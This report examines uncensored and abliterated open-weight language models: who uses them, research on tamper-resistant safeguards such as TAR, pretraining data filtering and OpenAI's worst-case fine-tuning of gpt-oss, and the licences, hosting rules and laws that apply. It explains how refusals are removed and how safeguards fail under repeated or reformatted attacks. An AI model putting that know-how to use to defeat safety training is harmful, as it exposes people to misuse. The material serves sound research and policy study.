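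Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 posts from three underground forums and found 32 about uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users advised people who wanted to run a model themselves. The posts show that criminals discuss these models, but the low number is weak evidence that criminals rarely use them, because the search relied on model names and sellers often hide which model they use.

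The reports about violent extremists are weaker. WXXI News reports that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. Nobody has identified the model or confirmed that the person used one. In the same report, a researcher who has tested abliterated models worries that they could respond to a lonely person's violent plans with cheerful encouragement. The risk is plausible, but he cites no case of it happening.

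### Fiction, security testing, research and private use

Apart from uncensored answers in general, makers most often advertise their models for fiction and role-play. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of 11,598 models and found erotic role-play in 3,446, erotic storytelling in 2,369, and offensive cybersecurity in only 413. These figures are a fairly reliable record of what makers advertise, since the method was right for 93 of the 100 models the researchers checked by hand.

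The researchers count both erotic categories as malicious. That label is too broad, because erotic fiction about adults is legal in many countries, whereas role-play involving children is serious and often a crime. Hartford said he made uncensored models partly to help people write other fiction, such as a crime novel with a convincing murderer. Role-play models can also help with this, but nobody has counted how many people use these models for it.

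Security testers attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do, and a chat model may refuse to help them. There is good evidence that people want models for this work. 10a Labs counted 257 cybersecurity tools on GitHub, compared with nine dedicated malware generators, and some companies publish models made for offensive security. But testers and criminals can use the same tools, so the number of tools doesn't show how many people use them lawfully.

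Researchers and companies need examples of harmful text to build and test moderation filters, and uncensored models can write them. Lin and colleagues similarly published the answers from their tests as a benchmark for other researchers. They also found 11 data sets of harmful text whose makers credited uncensored models. Developers could use such data to train a filter or to make another model that complies with harmful requests. The evidence for research use is solid but limited to a few cases.

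The only evidence for police use is a suggestion from the counterterrorism researcher WXXI News interviewed, who said officers could simulate possible attacks with a modified model but did not name a force that does. The need at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court is better documented, because researchers measured the models' refusals.

Private use may be the most common, and it is the hardest to study. A model on a home computer works without the internet, so its developer can't see what anyone asks. Some owners may want confidential help with medical or legal papers, some may dislike being lectured, and others may have picked the first model in Ollama's list. The best evidence comes from Lin and colleagues' manual review, in which most of the GitHub applications ran locally and had benign purposes. However, the review describes what developers intended, and users can ask a harmless-looking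 chatbot for anything. A survey of people who run models at home would reveal more about everyday use, although anyone using one for fraud would be unlikely to admit it.

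## Can developers make safety training last after release?

Fine-tuning on a hundred examples can remove a chat model's refusals, so researchers have looked for safeguards that are harder to train away. They want tamper-resistant models, which people can still adapt to a new language or a style of fiction but which resist learning to do harm. Results have been weak for refusals but better for dangerous specialist knowledge, mainly because a developer can avoid teaching that knowledge to the model.

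### A contest with a budget

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as a contest between a developer and an attacker. The developer builds a safeguard into the weights and publishes them. The attacker can then change the weights until the data or computing power runs out. The developer cannot respond, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

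The developer succeeds if the model is useful before the attack and still safe after it. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would give perfect protection but make the model useless. Someone who can afford to pretrain an equally good model has no need to attack this one, so Tamirisa and colleagues consider only attackers who spend far less than that.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare evaluating a model's safeguards with rating safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can open it. A developer making a similar claim about a model would state which changes to the weights its safeguards withstood, and how much data and computing power the attacker had.

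Comparing a model's safeguards to a safe makes them seem slightly stronger than they are. A burglar has to open each safe separately, but someone who defeats a model's safeguards can upload the modified model for others to download.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues developed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget a subject. The model then goes through two-level training intended to make that safeguard last.

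At the inner level, the software plays the attacker. It copies the current weights and briefly fine-tunes the copy on the subject that the model is supposed not to know. At the outer level, it plays the developer. It measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The aim is to find the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average over attacks of L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_useful(θ)

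Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_safety is low when the attacked copy is still safe. L_useful is low when the unattacked model predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity stays close to what it was. The two λs set the balance between these goals.

TAR treats the attacker's change to each weight as a fixed amount, because calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the outcome of a whole fine-tuning run would take too much computing. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and the attack moves it to 0.58. If the attacked copy would be safer with that weight 0.01 lower, TAR lowers the original to 0.49, on the assumption that the attack would again add 0.08. This assumption is only roughly true, because a different starting point would lead to a slightly different attack.

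The choice of L_safety made a large difference. An earlier method had tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss shot up in the first few steps of an attack but soon came down again. For dangerous knowledge they got better results by maximising the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions:

entropy = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

The sum runs over the possible next tokens t. If there were only four, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy would be about 0.17. If each had a probability of 0.25, the entropy would be about 1.39, the highest possible value for four tokens, and the copy would be picking among them at random. With training towards this goal, the model eventually resisted the simulated attacker for the whole run.

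The team applied TAR to Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested it on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge related to weapons without being dangerous themselves. Random guessing gives a score of 25%. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over 26 different attacks for biosecurity and 24 each for chemical security and cybersecurity. RMU is an older unlearning method.

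| Subject | Unprotected model | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | RMU, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

The attacks removed almost all of RMU's protection but left TAR's largely intact. However, TAR also lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points, and it protected less well against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated attacks.

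The team also tried to protect refusals, the behaviour that makers of uncensored models most want to change, this time using a preference-tuning loss for L_safety. TAR did little to protect them. After five kinds of fine-tuning, attempts to get a harmful answer from the TAR model succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct. The TAR model's conversation score dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

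### Repeating the tests

Qi and colleagues examined how much such results depend on the details of the test. They studied TAR and RepNoise, a method from the same year that trains a model to turn its internal activity on harmful questions into noise. They used the published models, code and data, but ran each attack five times, each time with the training examples in a different random order.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that two of the three attacks on TAR in this comparison failed completely and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. In the reruns, each of the three attacks raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the unprotected model's score. For RepNoise, the worst of the five runs was in some cases almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2-Chat. The original figures were accurate, since they fell within the range of the reruns, but they understated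 the worst case.

The worst case matters because an attacker can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A safeguard that works in most runs may therefore do little to stop an attacker who keeps trying.

Slightly changing the format of the test questions also raised an early version of the TAR model's biosecurity score from about 25% to over 45%, without any further training. The model had kept knowledge that the standard test did not detect. Tamirisa and colleagues had meanwhile found a fault in their training data and released a second version, whose score did not jump when the format changed.

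However, the second version often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model. It also gave harmful answers to 18.8% of the requests in HEx-PHI, up from 4.3%. Protecting one kind of knowledge had apparently weakened the model's ordinary refusals, much as other further training does.

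Qi and colleagues leave open the possibility of durable safeguards, and ask developers to state exactly which attacks a safeguard is meant to withstand and test it thoroughly against them. A safeguard that can't stop a determined attacker may still prevent a hobbyist from accidentally removing a model's refusals while fine-tuning it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to meaningfully hinder misuse. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure because people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights.

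### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed the relevant documents before pretraining. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used unfiltered text for one model, and for others they left out biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

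Their filter first counts terms from a list of specialist words. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, which were more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. The researchers trained a small language model on examples labelled by experts to identify which of the remaining documents to remove. A hospital's notice about hand-washing might contain one listed word and pass at once, while a vet's article about sick poultry might contain several and go to the model, which would probably let it through.

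The strictest version skips the second stage and removes every document the word list catches. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final part, including some harmless biology and perhaps the vet's article. A milder version used the second stage in the final part, where it removed only 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

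A model could score 46% on the WMDP biology questions without knowing any biology, just by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a second test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

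The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about it. By their account, earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, fail within a few hundred steps at most. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the best earlier safeguards. A hobbyist who trains a filtered model for an innocent purpose is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

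O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the filtered-out documents with false ones, on the theory that a misinformed model would be even harder to teach. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and sometimes raised the model's score on the dangerous subjects. They suspect that even false biology helped the model guess the answers.

### Why ignorance can outlast refusal

A model trained to refuse a request is still able to answer it. Someone who removes the refusal needs few examples or none, because the facts are already in the weights.

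Developers can filter harmful information out of the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to find the facts and teach them to the model one by one. Fine-tuning the model on a hundred examples of obedience won't help, because it would agree to answer but get the answer wrong.

This training still takes little compute. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of those used to pretrain the model, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. They expect good training text to be harder to get. The organisers of WMDP spent over $200,000 on its data sets and questions, which cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous subject. Gathering the real material could be harder and take more expertise, though nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

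A user can also put the missing facts in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked them with and without the paper's summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's processing of dangerous text made this attack much harder, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

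A user may be able to supply facts in a prompt that developers removed from the model. How serious this is depends on where the user finds them. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search engine can find the facts, the user could read them without a model. A model might still help by explaining a difficult text or applying it to a particular case. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), even successful removal seems insufficient for models that learn well from their prompts. Newer models tend to be better at learning from prompts, so the weakness may grow.

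### Harms that need no special knowledge

Filtering training data suits harms that depend on rare, precise facts, because only a small share of documents contain them. Most of what chat models refuse requires only common knowledge and skills. Writing an insult takes ordinary vocabulary and some idea of what hurts people, and faking a letter from a bank takes the same skills as writing a real one. A developer who removed every document that could teach a model to deceive would have to remove novels, history and much of the news, and the model would still learn to write persuasively from honest letters.

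Experiments fit this distinction. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune towards harm than models pretrained on unfiltered data. Earlier studies had found that such filtering could make a model easier to prompt into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to abuse to recognise and avoid it.

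O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering can suppress knowledge but not tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. Their evidence that it can suppress knowledge comes from one subject and one size of model. If they are right, a Dolphin model built on a perfectly filtered base would still write the villain's speech, the insults and the fake letter. It would be poor at advanced questions in the filtered subjects, but that would matter little to someone who wants an uncensored model for fiction.

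The *Deep Ignorance* models are very different from the models people use, because they are base models and are weaker than other open-weight models of their size. The tests used multiple-choice questions rather than practical work. A developer filtering a commercial model's training data would also have to decide how to separate dangerous biology from useful medicine, which the researchers avoided by using an existing test.

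### Newer evidence on filtering

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested the approach on models that learn from protein sequences rather than text. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses in the training data.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, the largest unfiltered model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest on viral proteins, but the largest filtered model scored only 0.071 higher than the smallest. On non-viral proteins, the gain was about 0.23 for both. Maiwald and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 that found the same trend in language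 models with up to 1.8 billion and 5 billion parameters.

However, further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size, but even for the largest model it was at most about $80, a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining. The experimenters already had the missing data, and the difficulty of getting such data is the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues rely on most. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also take less than $100 of computing if suitable text were available.

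They still describe strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. They also mention a related technique in which the developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network during training and deletes that part before release. The developer could then keep the complete version for trusted users and publish the reduced one, whereas filtering would require training two models.

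Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether *Deep Ignorance* measured resistance correctly. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they argue that showing information has been removed from a model doesn't prove the model will relearn it slowly, and that the measured resistance may be an artefact of the test. Their experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* models was small, with three runs of 293 updates each, so it casts doubt on the size of the effect without settling it, but the first point holds either way.

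### Testing for the worst before release

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and test before release what people could do with the model without them. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model family. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually report how often the released version refuses, although determined attackers may use a modified one. Mistral advertises this kind of refusal rate for its newest model.

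OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability, OpenAI's danger threshold, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology.

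To find out, OpenAI's researchers trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and kept these versions private. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They could reduce refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities.

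On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused the questions, while the modified version beat the human experts' baseline. Anyone who looked only at the first score would have badly underestimated the model. On another test, finding errors in laboratory procedures, even the modified version scored below the experts.

Overall, the modified models did worse than o3, a model that OpenAI offers only through its own services and had placed below the High threshold. In biology, the modified version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, the two performed about equally. Training for cybersecurity barely helped. None of the models, including o3, could complete the exercises on simulated computer networks without hints, mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools.

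On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to publicly available biological capabilities, but wouldn't significantly advance them. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study also offers a small test of filtering, because OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology data sets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model without the same reduction. Halving the data on a subject evidently isn't enough to keep a model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* removed every document that its filter caught, so the two studies' results don't conflict.

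OpenAI's test has limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. They had little training data for some skills, and a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. They didn't give rival open-weight models the same extra training, so the comparison probably understates what people could already do with those models. OpenAI ran most of the tests itself, and its own Safety Advisory Group reviewed them. The result is an estimate from August 2025, and people can keep modifying the weights with newer data and techniques.

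Comparing a new model with existing ones can also miss a gradual rise in risk. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, even as successive releases together pass a dangerous level of capability. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and say that developers should also consider a model's absolute capability. They expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach the High threshold if progress continues, and that safe releases will then need new methods, such as ways to stop people from tuning a model towards certain tasks.

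Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that, to its authors' knowledge, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has published such pre-release tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists careful selection of training data and testing under malicious fine-tuning among its priorities for open-weight models. Major developers have begun to adopt some of these techniques, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but how well the techniques work against real attackers remains uncertain.

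## What do licences, hosting sites and laws require?

Developers cannot reliably stop people training the refusals out of a published model, but they can forbid it in the licence. Mistral AI chose not to do this for Mixtral 8x7B. Meta restricts what people may do with Llama and with models made from it.

### Mixtral's licence and Meta's

Apache 2.0, the licence for Mixtral 8x7B, is a general software licence from 2004. Anyone may change the model, sell the result and use it for any purpose. People who republish it have to include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. They may set their own terms for their changes, so the maker of a Dolphin model could forbid fraud but doesn't have to.

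Meta wrote its own licence for Llama and has revised it with each generation. The licence allows fine-tuning but comes with an acceptable use policy. People who accept the licence agree not to use the model, or let others use it, for purposes such as terrorism, fraud, malicious code or unlicensed medical practice.

| | Mixtral 8x7B (Apache 2.0) | Llama 3 (Meta's licence) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and republishing | allowed | allowed |
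| Commercial use | allowed | allowed, except that companies with over 700 million monthly users at release need Meta's permission |
| Forbidden uses | none | those in the acceptable use policy |
| What a fine-tuner must pass on | the licence and notices | the licence, including the use policy |
| Name of a fine-tune | free choice, but no right to use Mistral's trademarks | must begin with "Llama 3" |

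The limits in Meta's licence also apply to fine-tunes of Llama and to merged models with a Llama parent. The Llama 3 licence requires the name of a derived model to begin with "Llama 3", but Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b has those words in the middle, which suggests that some hobbyists don't read the licence closely.

Whether removing refusals itself breaches Meta's policy depends on the Llama version. The policy for Llama 2 restricts what people do with the model and doesn't mention its refusals, so a novelist could remove them by fine-tuning without breaking the terms. By Llama 3.2, in September 2024, Meta had added a ban on intentionally removing "usage restrictions or other safety measures". On a plain reading, this covers abliteration even for a harmless purpose such as translating court rulings. But the policy doesn't define "safety measures", so the term could arguably mean separate filters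 such as Llama Guard.

Only Meta can enforce its licence. If someone breaks the terms, Meta can end their licence, and they must then delete the model. But Meta can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights, because a training program sets their values. If copyright doesn't protect them, Meta would have to rely on contract law, which is hard to use against someone who got a copy from a third party and never agreed to the licence.

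Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that ten leading developers all publish usage rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a user by closing their account, but this doesn't work once the user has downloaded the weights.

### Licence breaches by web services

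Lin and colleagues checked the licences of the 98 uncensored models they found behind 52 web services. They concluded that the services used 25 of the models (25.5%) commercially, although the licences forbid it. Twenty-five of the services (48%) used at least one such model.

These breaches concern licences that forbid commercial use, such as the non-commercial versions of Creative Commons, which individuals can attach to their own work. None involves Apache 2.0 or Meta's licence, because both allow commercial use. In some cases, then, the service probably ignored terms set by the hobbyist who had made the uncensored model.

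The true share of models used in breach of licence may be higher. Lin and colleagues couldn't determine the licence of ten models, and they looked only at commercial use. A service that used a Llama model to write child sexual abuse material would break Meta's use policy, but wouldn't count as a breach in this study. The researchers also relied on each model's own licence, and a hobbyist can put the wrong licence on a fine-tune.

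About 29% of the 52 services were free to use. Whether a free site counts as commercial depends on the licence and on how the site makes money, so some of the 25 cases may be open to dispute.

### What Hugging Face forbids

A hosting site can set stricter rules than a licence does. Hugging Face made consent the central value of its content rules in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023). It wanted users and makers to settle disputes in open discussion and planned to intervene only when necessary.

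Hugging Face's current content policy is dated 10 April 2025, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. The policy bans anything illegal and all sexual material involving minors. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* also quotes bans on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and on content meant to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove a model or close an account, and it reserves the right to act against material outside the listed categories. ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets no criteria for doing so.

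Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in the online publication Transformer, that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean designing it for an attack. Much therefore depends on how the maker describes the model. The same abliterated weights might be acceptable if the maker advertises them for writing crime novels, but not if the maker advertises them for breaking into networks.

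Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face on 2 September 2026. ConductAtlas saved the policy on 22 August and found no change when it checked again on 21 October. The deal hasn't closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

In a filing with the US financial regulator, Nvidia committed to letting people upload and download models of their choosing, "consistent with Hugging Face's existing practices" (IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*). This makes a general ban on uncensored models look unlikely. But Hugging Face already removes some models, so the commitment would still allow removals.

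### Labels, reports and removals

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or made with Heretic, according to Stokel-Walker.

Lin and colleagues found a "Not-For-All-Audiences" label on 1,916 of their 11,598 uncensored models (16.5%). Makers can add this label themselves to warn visitors about adult material, so their conclusion that Hugging Face had flagged those models for breaking its policy is probably too strong. Labelled models remain available to download.

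Hugging Face relies mainly on users to report problems. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone can report a model from the model's page, which opens a public discussion.

In early October 2026, the company took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as abliterated for offensive cyber use. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* cites the publication Hive Security as saying that the model had violated the content policy and that nothing linked the decision to Nvidia. The same maker's other abliterated version of GLM-5.3, whose name didn't mention attacks, was still online in November, but users had to accept conditions before downloading it.

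Hugging Face's removal of one model advertised for attacks does not look like part of a clear policy, because Stokel-Walker found several more that makers openly marketed for offensive hacking. The makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed only one model. The account of one large repackager has also disappeared from the site, but its owner may have closed it.

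Clearer rules wouldn't necessarily lead to more removals. Hugging Face's policy plainly forbids sexual content made without consent, yet Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that one user had uploaded more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude images of political figures. Hugging Face had removed some similar tools after earlier press investigations, but many others remained.

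Lin and colleagues want hosting sites to look for uncensored models themselves instead of waiting for reports. This would be hard to do fairly, because the list produced by their own detection method includes official releases such as Mistral 7B as well as community fine-tunes. The researchers sent their findings to six hosting sites. Two of them, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised improvements. OpenCSG hosted 2,473 of the models, and WiseModel hosted one.

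Removing a model from a hosting site also has a limited effect because other people may already have copies. Weidmann, who created Heretic, told NPR that he was working to keep his tool available if sites such as Hugging Face take down abliterated models (WXXI News).

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider in the EU

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it and put it on the EU market. Since August 2025, providers have had to write technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Someone who fine-tunes Llama could count as the developer of a new model, and would then have the same duties.

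Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The guidelines aren't binding, and the threshold only indicates how the Commission will apply the EU's AI Act.

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Llama 3 8B on 500,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 1.5 billion tokens. A standard estimate of the number of calculations in training is six times the parameters times the tokens. Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens:

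original: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

one third of that: 2.4 × 10²³

fine-tune: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁹) = 7.2 × 10¹⁹

The fine-tune used 0.01% of the compute used to train the original model. To become a provider, the hobbyist would have to use more than 3,000 times as much compute, training on about five trillion tokens.

Mistral AI has not disclosed how many tokens it used for Mixtral, so a modifier can't do the same calculation. For such cases, the guidelines set a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ calculations, or about 3.3 × 10²². (The figure is higher for the most powerful models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk.) Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral took three days on four A100 processors. Each can do at most about 312 trillion calculations per second at the precision normally used for training, so the whole run took no more than

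4 × (312 × 10¹²) × 259,200 seconds = 3.2 × 10²⁰

That is about 1% of the threshold, and the real figure was lower because processors rarely run at full speed. Cognitive Computations published this model before the duties took effect, but even today a hobbyist who did the same would not become a provider.

The threshold measures how much computing someone used, not how much the model's behaviour changed. Removing refusals by fine-tuning takes very little computing, and abliteration involves no training. A company that taught Llama a new language with several trillion tokens of text could become a provider even if the model still refused everything it had before. The threshold makes sense if the rule is meant to document large training runs, but it does little about uncensored models.

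Anyone who crossed the threshold would have to document only the modification, including any new training data. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of the documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Apache 2.0 qualifies for the exemption, but Meta's licence does not, because the guidelines exclude licences that set conditions based on the number of users.

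A hobbyist below the threshold can still have duties under other parts of the Act if they build a product with the model. For example, they generally have to make clear to users of a public chatbot that they are talking to a machine, and a tool for screening job applicants falls under the rules for high-risk systems.

### The United States

No federal law specifically forbids publishing abliterated models, and people download most of them free from public websites. WXXI News reports that NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the Department of Homeland Security, hosted a demonstration of such models for members of the House of Representatives in late April 2026. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available the software was "on kind of the black market".

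The federal debate that followed was about open-weight models in general, especially Chinese ones. In July, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the government could press companies to avoid Chinese models without banning them. The previous year, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which restricts trade with the organisations on it. Since 38% of the modified models in 10a Labs' count are based on Chinese ones, such measures could affect which models hobbyists choose to modify. But the measures wouldn't stop anyone from removing refusals from Llama, or from a Chinese model they had already downloaded.

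The debate intensified after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony* reports that safety guardrails complicated the defenders' work, and that a Chinese open-weight model succeeded where leading American models had failed. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading developers of closed models of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

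Nvidia, Hugging Face, Meta and Mistral were among those that signed a July letter against broad restrictions on open weights, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. The signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but called for targeted safeguards rather than broad restrictions. All four companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, because each publishes open-weight models, hosts them or sells the chips they run on.

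State laws mention modification more often, but they rarely apply to hobbyists. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵, so fine-tunes of Llama 3 and Mixtral fall well below the threshold.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring the developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from modified versions as well as the originals. A fine-tuner would have taken over that responsibility only after spending more than $10 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

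Lin and colleagues mention two other state laws, the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act and the California AI Transparency Act. As passed in 2024, the Colorado law counted anyone who intentionally and substantially modified an AI system as a developer, but its duties concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The California law requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio. A provider that learns a licensee has modified its system so that it can no longer mark content must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This rule doesn't cover text, but a similar rule for refusals would have serious consequences for community fine-tunes.

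Ordinary criminal law still applies to what people do with a model. Someone who uses a Dolphin model to write a letter that defrauds a pensioner commits fraud, just as if they had written it themselves.

### Services that sell access

Some companies run modified models on their own servers and charge for access. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, summarising a TechCrunch report, describes one that offers models such as a modified GLM-5.3 through a web browser or directly to customers' software. It advertises them for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. A co-founder said the goal is to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. The company lets customers set their own guardrails. It said it was working on preventing violence, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

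A service that runs models for customers has more control over how people use them than someone who publishes weights. It can block requests, keep records and close accounts, and a court can order it to stop. If it runs a Llama model, Meta's policy also makes it responsible for what it allows customers to do.

Many of these services also depend on other companies. Lin and colleagues found that 71% of the 52 services they studied also offered models with ordinary safeguards, including closed models such as GPT-4o. Muah.AI, the erotic role-play service that ran Dolphin models, charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month and included GPT-4 in its more expensive subscriptions. OpenAI can cut off customers that break its rules, so a service like this could lose a model it uses to sell those subscriptions.

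## Should models without built-in refusals be published?

Laws and licences rarely stop a hobbyist from publishing a model that seldom refuses, so most makers have to decide for themselves whether they should. In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford gave four arguments for publishing such models. He wanted them to exist as an alternative, but called it "unarguably a good thing" that popular public chatbots resist answering dangerous questions.

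### Whose values?

Hartford's first argument is that every group deserves its own model, including Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims. He says a chat model's refusals and opinions reflect somebody's values, and he thought ChatGPT's reflected American popular culture and law, with a liberal slant. In his view, no set of values is right for everyone, and even if one were, there is no reason it should be OpenAI's.

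Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make a similar but nonpartisan argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A company that keeps its weights private decides alone what its model may say. As more people get information through such models, that decision affects them much as a social media platform's rules do. If the weights are open, people who disagree with the decision can change the model.

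This works well for politics and religion, but objections to most dangerous requests don't depend on culture. Christians and Muslims both object to fraud, for example. A group that dislikes OpenAI's views on abortion needs a model with different views, which could still refuse to help a fraudster. Removing refusals also doesn't make a model neutral. Hartford trained his early models largely on ChatGPT's answers, which can be slanted even when they aren't refusals.

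Hartford could reply that somebody has to decide which subjects are contested, and that companies can't be trusted to do it. DeepSeek's model refused to discuss Taiwan as well as weapons. This is a good reason to let people change what a model refuses, but a weaker reason to publish a model without built-in refusals, unless such a model is the best starting point for adding new ones, as Hartford claims in his fourth argument.

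### Refusals that block legitimate work

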